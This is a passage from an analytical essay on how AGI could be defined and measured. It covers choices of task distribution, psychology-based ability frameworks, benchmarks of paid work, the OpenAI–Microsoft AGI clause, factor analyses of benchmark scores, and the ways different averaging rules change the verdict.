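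Majumdar's relativity theorem states that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. Majumdar proves this with one task that the system does well and one that it does badly. One distribution puts all its weight on the first task, and the other puts all its weight on the second. With the pass marks set between the two results, the system passes under the first distribution and fails under the second.

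Nobody would propose either distribution as a test of general intelligence, so the proof doesn't show how much reasonable tests would disagree. The proof is also incomplete, because some of the axioms require an improvement, for instance from earlier practice, which a high score on one task doesn't guarantee. A well-chosen example would fill this gap. The theorem is useful for its conceptual point that anyone who claims a system is AGI is relying on some distribution of tasks, stated or not.

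The fragility theorem shows that changing the distribution can overturn the verdict if the system fails at least one task. The proof adds a little of a failed task to the original distribution until the system no longer has enough breadth. The theorem covers only changes larger than the failure rate that the test tolerates, so it doesn't support Majumdar's claim that "arbitrarily small" changes are enough.

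Suppose a system fails on 5% of the tasks by weight and the test tolerates 10%. If a failed task is added as a share *s* of the new mixture, the failure rate becomes 5% + 95% × *s*, which exceeds 10% only when *s* is more than about 5.3%. Moving weight directly from solved tasks to failed ones would take slightly less, just over five percentage points. If the system already failed on 9.9% of the tasks by weight, adding a failed task with a share of about 0.1% would be enough.

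The proof shows only that a verdict close to the pass mark is fragile, which is true of any exam. That can still matter a good deal in practice, because a 5% shift means replacing about five tasks in a suite of a hundred, and two sensible authors could easily differ by much more.

Some of Majumdar's other results are weaker. The theorem on the impossibility of universal robustness contains an error. Its last step requires 1 to be no greater than 1 minus the tolerated failure rate, which is false unless the test tolerates no failures. Another theorem is that no program can read the code of any system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. The proof relies on a classic result about programs with no limit on running time, but Majumdar's agents have a limited budget. If the set of tasks is finite, a tester can run the system on all of them.

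Majumdar also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. That is a fair criticism of many forecasts, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus question, which specifies its tasks.

### Can a finite test stand for everything?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that giving up on weights from pure mathematics and just making the test as broad as possible won't work either. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet from Sesame Street, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. Its rooms include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", opens onto the street.

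Raji and colleagues object to benchmarks that claim to measure vision or language understanding in general. They set AGI aside, but their argument applies even more strongly to a test that claims to cover vision, language and everything else. Their objection concerns construct validity, or whether a test measures the quality it is supposed to measure. One of their examples is GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks. Its creators collected 30 proposals by informally surveying colleagues, then cut them to fewer than ten, partly on practical criteria such as licensing. ImageNet looks similarly arbitrary. It took its categories from a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for another purpose, and 45% of the photographs in one version came from the United States, against about 1% each from China and India. A high score on such a benchmark may be useful evidence that a program can do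 these particular tasks, but not that it understands language or can see.

Raji and colleagues put much of the blame on the fact that any dataset is finite, which seems to me the less convincing part of their argument.

A pollster can learn a lot about a country by sampling a thousand people from a known population according to a known rule. ImageNet and GLUE had no such population to sample from, because nobody has a list of everything there is to see or say. This is the more serious objection, and it explains why Raji and colleagues don't think adding more tasks to a benchmark would help.

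*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) also objects that a definition based on performance, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, commits testers to an "ever growing set of tasks", since people keep inventing new kinds of work. This is a real difficulty, but it doesn't rule out a list, because a test could carry a date and cover, for instance, the work that people did in 2026.

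Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the ability to learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and to learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure how fast a system learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's measure. But a system might learn card games quickly and languages slowly, so a tester still has to choose which new tasks to set. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the choice to tasks that have "utility", but leave others to define it. Their proposal changes what the tester measures on each task, but it still needs a list of tasks.

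### Restricting the tasks to those people face

Most people who talk about AGI don't mean the ability to do every possible task. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have both accused LeCun's side of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argues that human brains are extremely general because they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

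Goldfeder and colleagues have the better case on the facts about people. Yampolskiy collects striking examples, including one from Chollet about finding routes through a set of points on a map. People are fairly good at finding a short route, but when they have to find the longest one, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. LeCun offers a thought experiment in which a surgeon scrambles the million or so fibres of a baby's optic nerve. The brain would receive the same information in a different order, but LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. A learning program that ignored the order of its inputs wouldn't be affected.

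None of this undermines a definition of AGI as matching human ability. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that such definitions are inconsistent because human ability isn't truly general, but this is mostly a dispute about the word "general". A general practitioner, for example, doesn't do brain surgery. If "general" had to mean every possible task, people would fail the test, and we couldn't use it to judge whether a machine had caught up with them.

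The question makes sense again once the tasks are limited to those that people face. The no-free-lunch theorems no longer imply that all systems tie, and a tester can draw a sample of tasks, at least if someone can describe the population well enough. In principle, two systems could then get different scores for a good reason.

The restriction is still a choice, though, and most of the disagreement about AGI can become disagreement about that choice. Majumdar observes that if one narrows the tasks until a system can solve every one, the content of the claim lies entirely in how they were narrowed. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, describe a related dilemma in designing intelligent systems. The more a designer assumes about the world, the more efficient the system can be, but the greater the risk that the assumptions are wrong. Test designers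 have a similar problem. A suite of office tasks in English is relatively easy to build and score, but a high mark on it is weak evidence of how well a system would handle farming tasks in Kenya.

A test's purpose can justify restricting its tasks. A regulator worried about cyberattacks has good reason to give hacking more weight than cooking, and a family that wants a household robot has good reason to do the opposite. Both lists can be right for their users. A test of AGI as such has no single user whose needs could determine the list, so its author has to justify the list in some other way, usually by appealing to what human minds can do or to what people do for a living.

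## Can human abilities or human jobs supply the list?

Psychologists have tested human minds for more than a century, and governments keep detailed records of paid work. A test author who borrows a list from either source can at least show that it wasn't drawn up to suit a particular machine. Since 2025, several groups have built AI tests this way.

### How psychologists map human abilities

The best-known map of human abilities is the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Its evidence comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for studying which test scores go together. Suppose a few thousand people take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, mentally rotating shapes and tracing a path through a maze. People with large vocabularies usually know a lot of facts too, and people who are good at rotating shapes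 are usually good at mazes. The link between vocabulary and mazes is weaker. A statistician can account for this pattern by assuming two underlying abilities, one verbal and one spatial, each affecting two of the tests.

In a 1993 book, Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of mental test scores and arranged the abilities he found in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering pairs of words. These group into a handful of broad abilities, such as visual processing or reasoning about unfamiliar problems. General intelligence is at the top, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do at least slightly better on all the others. Later researchers merged Carroll's scheme with an earlier one by Cattell and Horn, and most major intelligence tests that clinicians use now follow the combined scheme.

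The theory has critics even as a description of people. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2019 that the data support general intelligence much better than they support the separate broad abilities. But test authors who want a list need the broad abilities, because they can't work out what to test from "general intelligence" alone.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns CHC theory into a scoring scheme for machines. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory, is a co-author. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The scheme has ten abilities worth 10% each, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

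| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with dice | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Discover a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just watched | 2% | 4% |
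| Long-term memory storage | Recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

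(An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58%.) Each ability divides into smaller parts. In memory retrieval, for example, six points are for producing ideas and words fluently and four are for not making things up. One question asks how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. Both models got four of the six points for fluency and none of the four for not making things up.

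Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks but deliberately don't supply a fixed dataset. Anyone can put the questions to a system by hand, or use whatever published test is best at the time. This makes the scheme harder to game, because a developer can't train on a set of questions that doesn't exist yet. But two careful graders could give the same system different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect people to publish competing estimates. That is reasonable for a diagnostic tool, but a bet or a contract would need someone to settle the disagreement.

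GPT-5 lost most of its points on sight, sound and memory. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) examined each gap in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. (Adam Khoja is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.) On part of a spatial reasoning test called SPACE, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against 43.8% for a model from the previous year and 88.9% for the average person. The best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close almost all of these gaps. The exception was long-term memory storage, where both models scored zero because they learn nothing lasting after their training ends. Khoja and Hiscott thought fixing this would take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the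 end of 2030.

Nobody seems to have kept the official score up to date. Hendrycks and colleagues' web page for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which objects that averaging lets strong abilities hide missing ones, covers several newer models, but it scores them on 17 other benchmarks. Since the ARC-AGI-3 games also require a player to work out hidden rules from feedback, GPT-6 Astra would probably do better than GPT-5 at on-the-spot reasoning, but that isn't enough to calculate its total score.

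The scheme also has no measured human score. It is supposed to cover what well-educated people can often do, but one sample question asks for the molecular geometry of sulphur tetrafluoride and another for the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Many graduates would get both wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college education guarantees. If a typical graduate would score, say, 85%, a pass mark of 100% is well above the level in the definition.

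### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of human comparisons among its main criticisms of earlier work. Shane Legg is a co-author, and the paper's framework, which comes from Google DeepMind, fills in the first stage of Legg's test, in which a system has to match people on a broad range of cognitive tasks.

They draw on psychology and neuroscience generally, rather than on CHC theory alone, and identify ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

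The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out from developers, vary in format and difficulty, and isolate one faculty as far as possible. A third party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent the adult population with at least a secondary education.
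3. Testers work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty. The ten percentages form its profile, with no overall total.

Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties has matched at least half of the human sample on each.

That last statement needs care, because the half may be made up of different people for each faculty. If scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the true figure is higher. It would be one in eleven if the scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5. Scoring above the median on all ten is therefore a much higher standard than being an average person, and most people would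 fail it. Under the same assumptions, a system that only just met it would beat about one person in eleven on all ten.

Burnell and colleagues have not yet scored a real system, and the profiles they print are of three imaginary ones. Some of the tests needed to score a real one are missing. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the public announcement of the framework, name five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. (The paper itself names four, leaving out executive functions.) Google launched a public contest to design tests for these five. In March 2026, then, half of the faculties on the list lacked adequate tests.

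The two frameworks also disagree about what belongs on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues give mathematics a tenth of the score, but Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind don't include it among their faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed another tenth, whereas DeepMind wants testers to record it separately because it depends partly on the hardware. DeepMind lists metacognition and attention as faculties, but Hendrycks and colleagues have no heading for either and spread social skills over several abilities. DeepMind counts control of a body under "generation", while Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical skills. Both groups read much the same psychology, so that research evidently narrows the choice of abilities but doesn't settle it.

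### Do abilities found in people describe machines?

CHC theory is based on how scores vary between people, and scores may not vary in the same way between machines. Psychologists rely on these patterns whenever they use a short test. A 20-minute puzzle test helps predict how a person will cope with an unfamiliar job because people who do well at one tend to do well at the other, but this may not be true of machines. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest brain damage in a person.

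Raven's Progressive Matrices, for example, is a test made of visual patterns that measures reasoning in people with normal eyesight, because they can all see the patterns. When the top models were given the puzzles as pictures, the test mostly measured their visual perception. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models did worse than most people on the pictures, but when testers described the same puzzles in words, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people.

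Factor analysis can also miss abilities that nearly everyone has. If everyone in a study could recognise their own kitchen, their scores on that test would be identical and couldn't correlate with anything. A machine might lack such an ability. Most of the tasks that Toby Walsh expects an eight-year-old to manage and Astra to fail presumably require abilities of this kind.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, so any test has to start with them. They treat each published dataset as necessary but not sufficient evidence of an ability, and recommend rewording questions to check whether a model still scores well. They also cite research by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, among others, which found that many capabilities of AI models rise with the computing power used to train them. That shows some common structure in machines, but not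 that it has the same ten parts, since larger models could be better at everything for reasons unrelated to human psychology.

Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for machines, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as sensing distance with lasers. They call their taxonomy a starting point and make no claim about what happens inside a system. They hypothesize only that a machine with a serious weakness in any faculty will fail at some things most people can do, and they say researchers still have to test this.

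The replies are good enough to defend a checklist in practice. A driving examiner can test parking without a theory of how drivers' brains work, and a tester can check whether a machine remembers last week's conversation. But without the claim that the factors carry over to machines, the tester can't treat a short test as a measure of a broad ability. Each heading then needs a wide sample of tasks, and someone has to decide what "memory" or "social cognition" covers, which repeats the problem of choosing AGI tasks on a smaller scale.

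The two groups also differ over tools. Hendrycks and colleagues object to "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to disguise a weakness. For instance, it may rely on a very long transcript because it can't form lasting memories. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, since companies often don't disclose how the parts work. They admit that this can spoil a test, because a system that looks up a historical date on the internet has not shown that it remembers it. They would therefore give the people in the comparison the same tools. A simpler answer for memory may be a test that lasts for weeks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that long transcripts fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, so such a test would expose the weakness without anyone having to look inside the system.

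### Sampling paid work

Neither framework tries to measure economic value. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems on actual work as well, and cite GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, two benchmarks that do so.

Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025. It covers the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of America's gross domestic product. Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the largest total pay among those where most of the work was digital. People in these 44 occupations, which include lawyers, nurses and mechanical engineers, together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours, and 220 of the tasks are public.

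Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the AI's is better, as good or worse. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83% for GPT-5.4. Human graders agreed with one another only about 71% of the time, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

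Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, runs a cheaper version that VentureBeat describes as a test of whether AI can do your job. An AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the work of two systems at a time, and the results feed into a chess-style rating. In early 2026 GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1,428 to 1,399, so it would be expected to win about 54% of their contests. These ratings rank the systems against one another but don't measure whether any of them is as good as a professional.

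The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture and game development. The average project had taken about 29 hours and cost about $630. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the launch, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which accounted for a little over 1% of what clients had paid for all 240.

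GPT-5 was tested on both that autumn. It matched or beat the professional on 39% of GDPval's public tasks but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects to the required standard. The freelance projects were longer and involved far more video, 3D models and other media, so both figures could be right. But as estimates of the share of paid digital work GPT-5 could do in late 2025, they differ by a factor of more than twenty. The freelance results date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to what Astra could do.

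### What a sample of paid work leaves out

A high score on GDPval means that a system can produce documents that professionals rate as highly as their colleagues' work. That is impressive and commercially useful, but it is only part of the job. Each task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas a lawyer spends much of the day finding out what the client wants. The tasks for nurses cover care plans and other paperwork but not changing a dressing.

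GDPval isn't truly weighted by wages either. An occupation's total pay determines whether it is included, but every included occupation contributes the same number of tasks. A test that followed OpenAI's charter more closely would have to give more weight to occupations with higher total pay.

Even perfect wage weights would give no weight to unpaid work. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2018 that people spend 16.4 billion hours a day on unpaid care, equal to two billion people working full-time. Bringing up a child surely draws on general intelligence at least as much as processing an insurance claim does. Both benchmarks also leave out physical work, even though it is paid, so a system that cannot control a body could get full marks.

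Lists of jobs also leave out work that doesn't exist yet. The economist David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. A list drawn up in 1940 would have left out most of what those people did. Today's lists presumably omit many future jobs, and we would expect a generally intelligent system to cope with those too.

AI itself also changes the weights. Imagine an economy that spends $60 billion a year on writing reports and $40 billion on home care, and a system that can write the reports but can't do the care. It can do 60% of the work by value, so it passes a test that requires "most" of it. Employers adopt it and the price of a report falls by nine-tenths. If they buy the same number of reports as before, they now spend only $6 billion on them, and reports make up 13% of the total. The system is no worse than before,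 but under the new weights it fails. (If cheap reports led employers to buy ten times as many, the weights wouldn't change.)

The human standard also changes. As professionals come to rely on AI, a system is compared with an expert who uses AI, which is harder to beat. A tester can avoid both problems by using prices and human work from a stated date. That would suit a forecaster who wants to settle a bet, but an employer in 2030 would have less use for a measure of how well a system does the jobs of 2024.

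### A contract that depended on the answer

Fortune (2025) reported that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that decision would determine what happened to Microsoft's rights under their contract. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would announce AGI too early, and the definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to give Microsoft much basis for disputing the claim.

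The reported alternative, a profit of about $100 billion, would have been far easier to check, but profit is a bad measure of generality. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A company with a general system might also make little money if its competitors had one too.

The expert panel that the companies added that October could end some of Microsoft's benefits by verifying AGI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced, OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would have access to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if the panel verified AGI, so the companies had already limited the damage a declaration could do. The announcement did not name the panel's members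 or the tests they would use. The experts would have had to choose the tasks and the pass mark themselves, and whichever company lost could have hired other experts to defend a different choice.

In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been reached had not changed. Two months later they replaced most of this with fixed dates, and OpenAI announced that its payments would also have a total cap and that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. Greg Brockman confirmed this in September, saying in remarks quoted by Siegler that the term "AGI" was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. OpenAI never publicly declared AGI while the clause was in force, so the panel had no such declaration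 to verify.

OpenAI's contracts still contain private milestones. According to GeekWire, filings on Amazon's investment in the company describe an event that would require Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days. The definition of that event is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether it relates to AGI.

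## How much does the verdict depend on which tasks are chosen and how they are weighted?

The lack of an agreed list of tasks would matter much less if the AI systems that did best on exam questions also did best at freelance projects, puzzles and everything else. Any sensible list would then produce the same ranking, and a tester could use the cheapest list. Several researchers have looked for this pattern in published benchmark scores and have largely found it.

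### One factor behind many scores

They apply the factor analysis that psychologists use on people to AI models, and measure how much of the variation in scores a single hidden quantity can explain. If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the best such quantity would explain only about a twelfth of the variation. If every pair had a correlation of 0.79 (where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together), it would explain 81%.

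Real scores look much like the second case. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) analysed Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from July 2026, counting a model at two reasoning-effort settings as two configurations. Of the 421 configurations with enough scores to qualify, 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. Four of the benchmarks, including GDPval, represent paid work, but they didn't form a separate factor. A plain average of the other benchmarks accounted for 77% of the variation in scores on these four, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81%. For ranking models, then, the choice between jobs and academic tests seems to matter less than one might expect. But none of the twelve benchmarks involves pictures or sound. Zhu left out the only multimodal one because too few models had taken it.

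Earlier studies mostly agree. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one dominant factor, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). One exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three factors among 29 early models, a much smaller sample than Ilić and Gignac's. The largest of the three, "comprehension", explained only a third of the shared variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

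| Study | Models | Tests | Share explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33% of shared variation |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of all variation |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variation |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variation |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% of shared variation |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, since some studies count only the variation that the benchmarks share. Still, they are high compared with the 40–60% that Krakauer gives as the usual figure for people.

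### Why the scores rise together

The correlations are strong partly because these studies mix old and new models. If children aged 5 to 15 took a spelling test and ran a race, the older ones would do better at both, so the results would correlate strongly even though spelling has little to do with running. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the trend over time cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain. The same adjustment cut Krakauer's figure from 90% to 77%. So models of the same age also differ in something general, but less than the unadjusted figures suggest.

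Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as models specialise. On four of the tests, it explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. Four models are far too few to establish a decline, as Krakauer acknowledges, and Zhu's newer, larger sample still has a strong common factor.

A strong factor could also come from developers training on everything at once. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI progress, describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability drives performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want all of the abilities and developers work on each one.

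Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch did find one hint of the contingent world, in a second, much weaker pattern. Some models were good at working through tasks on a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced maths, and most of these were versions of Anthropic's Claude. That fits Anthropic's known focus on coding, although the pattern was only borderline significant.

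In the deep world, today's scores would also predict how a system handles a kind of task nobody has tried, and the choice of tasks would hardly matter. In the contingent world, the prediction would hold only for the kinds of tasks that developers had trained for. Epoch suggests checking whether scores on a very unusual benchmark follow the common factor, but outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't tell which benchmarks would be unusual.

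### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch uses the common factor to compare models that have taken different tests. The idea comes from educational testing. If one pupil took exams A and B and another took B and C, their results on B help to show whether A was harder than C. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores.

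Two of its benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, the expected scores are 59% and 72%, so 59% on WeirdML is evidence of the same capability as 72% on ARC-AGI.

The index currently covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but Epoch chooses the benchmarks, looking for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the scores are meaningful only relative to one another, so passing a particular score, such as 170, wouldn't mean a model had reached AGI.

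### Where benchmarks disagree

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. If scores followed bell curves, two benchmarks with this correlation would rank about one in four pairs of models in opposite orders, and the share would be higher among models with similar scores.

On 14 of the about 100 software engineering tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the scores of the two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, differ by at least 40 percentage points. Claude is ahead on eight of these tasks and Astra on six. A tester could therefore make either model look far better by choosing which software engineering tasks to include.

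*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) compares the ARC-AGI puzzles with LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The two rank models quite differently. This is some evidence against a single factor, but people may prefer an answer for its tone or layout, so one wouldn't expect votes to track puzzle-solving very closely.

Dhar and colleagues conclude that testers should stop looking for "intelligence" and instead measure generality, which they define as average performance over a distribution of tasks. They want a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing rather than a fixed list, so someone still has to choose the distribution. They also want to measure how tightly a system's successes cluster along a scale of difficulty. Oddly, under their formula, a system that solved every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing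 harder would count as nearly three times as general as one that solved every task up to difficulty 10.

Even if every benchmark ranked models identically, a system could be very bad at some of the tasks. Suppose three models score 30, 60 and 90 on law questions and 1, 2 and 3 on household chores. The scores correlate perfectly and a single factor explains all the variation, yet the best model can do almost no chores. Factor analysis can't detect this because it uses only the differences between models, not how high their scores are.

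Haznitrama and colleagues found something similar in practice. They gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to reopen empty ones. Eleven people averaged 0.98 out of 1 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. Several models scored close to zero on the harder picture version, although they had the same record. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the experimenters added a description in words. Yet across the ten models, the overall score on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. Better models did better on both, but that doesn't make the failures on an easy task any less real. (Newer models may well have overcome them.)

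### What the choice of average does

A system that scores 90 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth has an arithmetic mean (the ordinary average) of 81, but a geometric mean (the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together) of 0. A system that scores 60 on everything gets 60 either way, so the two averages rank these systems in opposite orders. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. If the first system scored 1 instead of 0 on its worst ability, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 57.

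The ten-ability definition of Hendrycks and colleagues uses the ordinary average. Fares Fourati objected in October 2025, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, that this lets excellent maths make up for having no long-term memory. Fourati's alternative starts from a family of averages:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ability scores, and p sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. The formula gives the ordinary average when p is 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. The final "coherence" score is the average of AGI(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

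| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric mean is 0. The table has 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formula from breaking down. Using a thousandth instead would give a geometric mean of 31% and a coherence score of 29%.

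The verdict also depends on how abilities are grouped. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as two abilities, on which GPT-5 scored 0% and 40%. Combining them into one ability with a score of 20% would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 0% to 55%, but its ordinary average only from 58% to 62%. A stricter average thus makes the result depend more on how abilities are grouped.

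Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a disabling weakness. Someone who couldn't form new memories would struggle in most jobs, however good they were at maths. But the geometric mean would also give 0 to a blind person with full marks for everything except vision, which is clearly wrong as a measure of general intelligence. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5 Pro's 18% on the second ARC-AGI benchmark, but this is weak support because percentages on different tests have no particular reason to match.

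### Rating tasks and systems together

An ordinary average also hides how much harder some test cases are than others. In *AGI-Elo*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) deal with this by adapting chess ratings. Each attempt at a test case counts as a match between the system and the case. If the system succeeds, it gains rating points and the case loses some, with larger changes for surprising results. After many matches, cases that defeat strong systems have high ratings. Sun and colleagues applied this method to six datasets covering photographs, exam questions, programming and driving. For sorting photographs alone, they ran a million matches between 20 models and 5,000 pictures.

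Their driving example has four traffic situations, with these predicted success rates:

| Difficulty rating of the situation | Best AI (rated 2041) | Human expert (rated 2252) |
|---|---|---|
| 1099 | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 1521 | 94.7% | 98.7% |
| 1875 | 76.0% | 93.0% |
| 2273 | 17.2% | 46.7% |

On a test that used each situation once, the AI would trail the expert by about 13 percentage points. If 97 of every 100 cases used the easiest situation and the other three situations appeared once each, the gap would shrink to about one point, even though neither driver had changed.

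A driver would need a rating of 3071 to have a 99% chance of succeeding in the hardest situation, and the human expert is rated more than 800 points lower. A pass mark set at human level is therefore far below one set at near-perfect driving, and a regulator can't use the ratings to decide between them. AGI-Elo also gives no rule for combining driving with exam questions, since each rating describes skill at a particular task.

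### Putting people on the same scale

Judging whether a system has reached human generality requires comparing it with people, but the common factor no longer fits the scores once people are included. Most people do very well on the ARC-AGI puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* had to drop 8 of the 38 benchmarks to fit people onto Epoch's scale.

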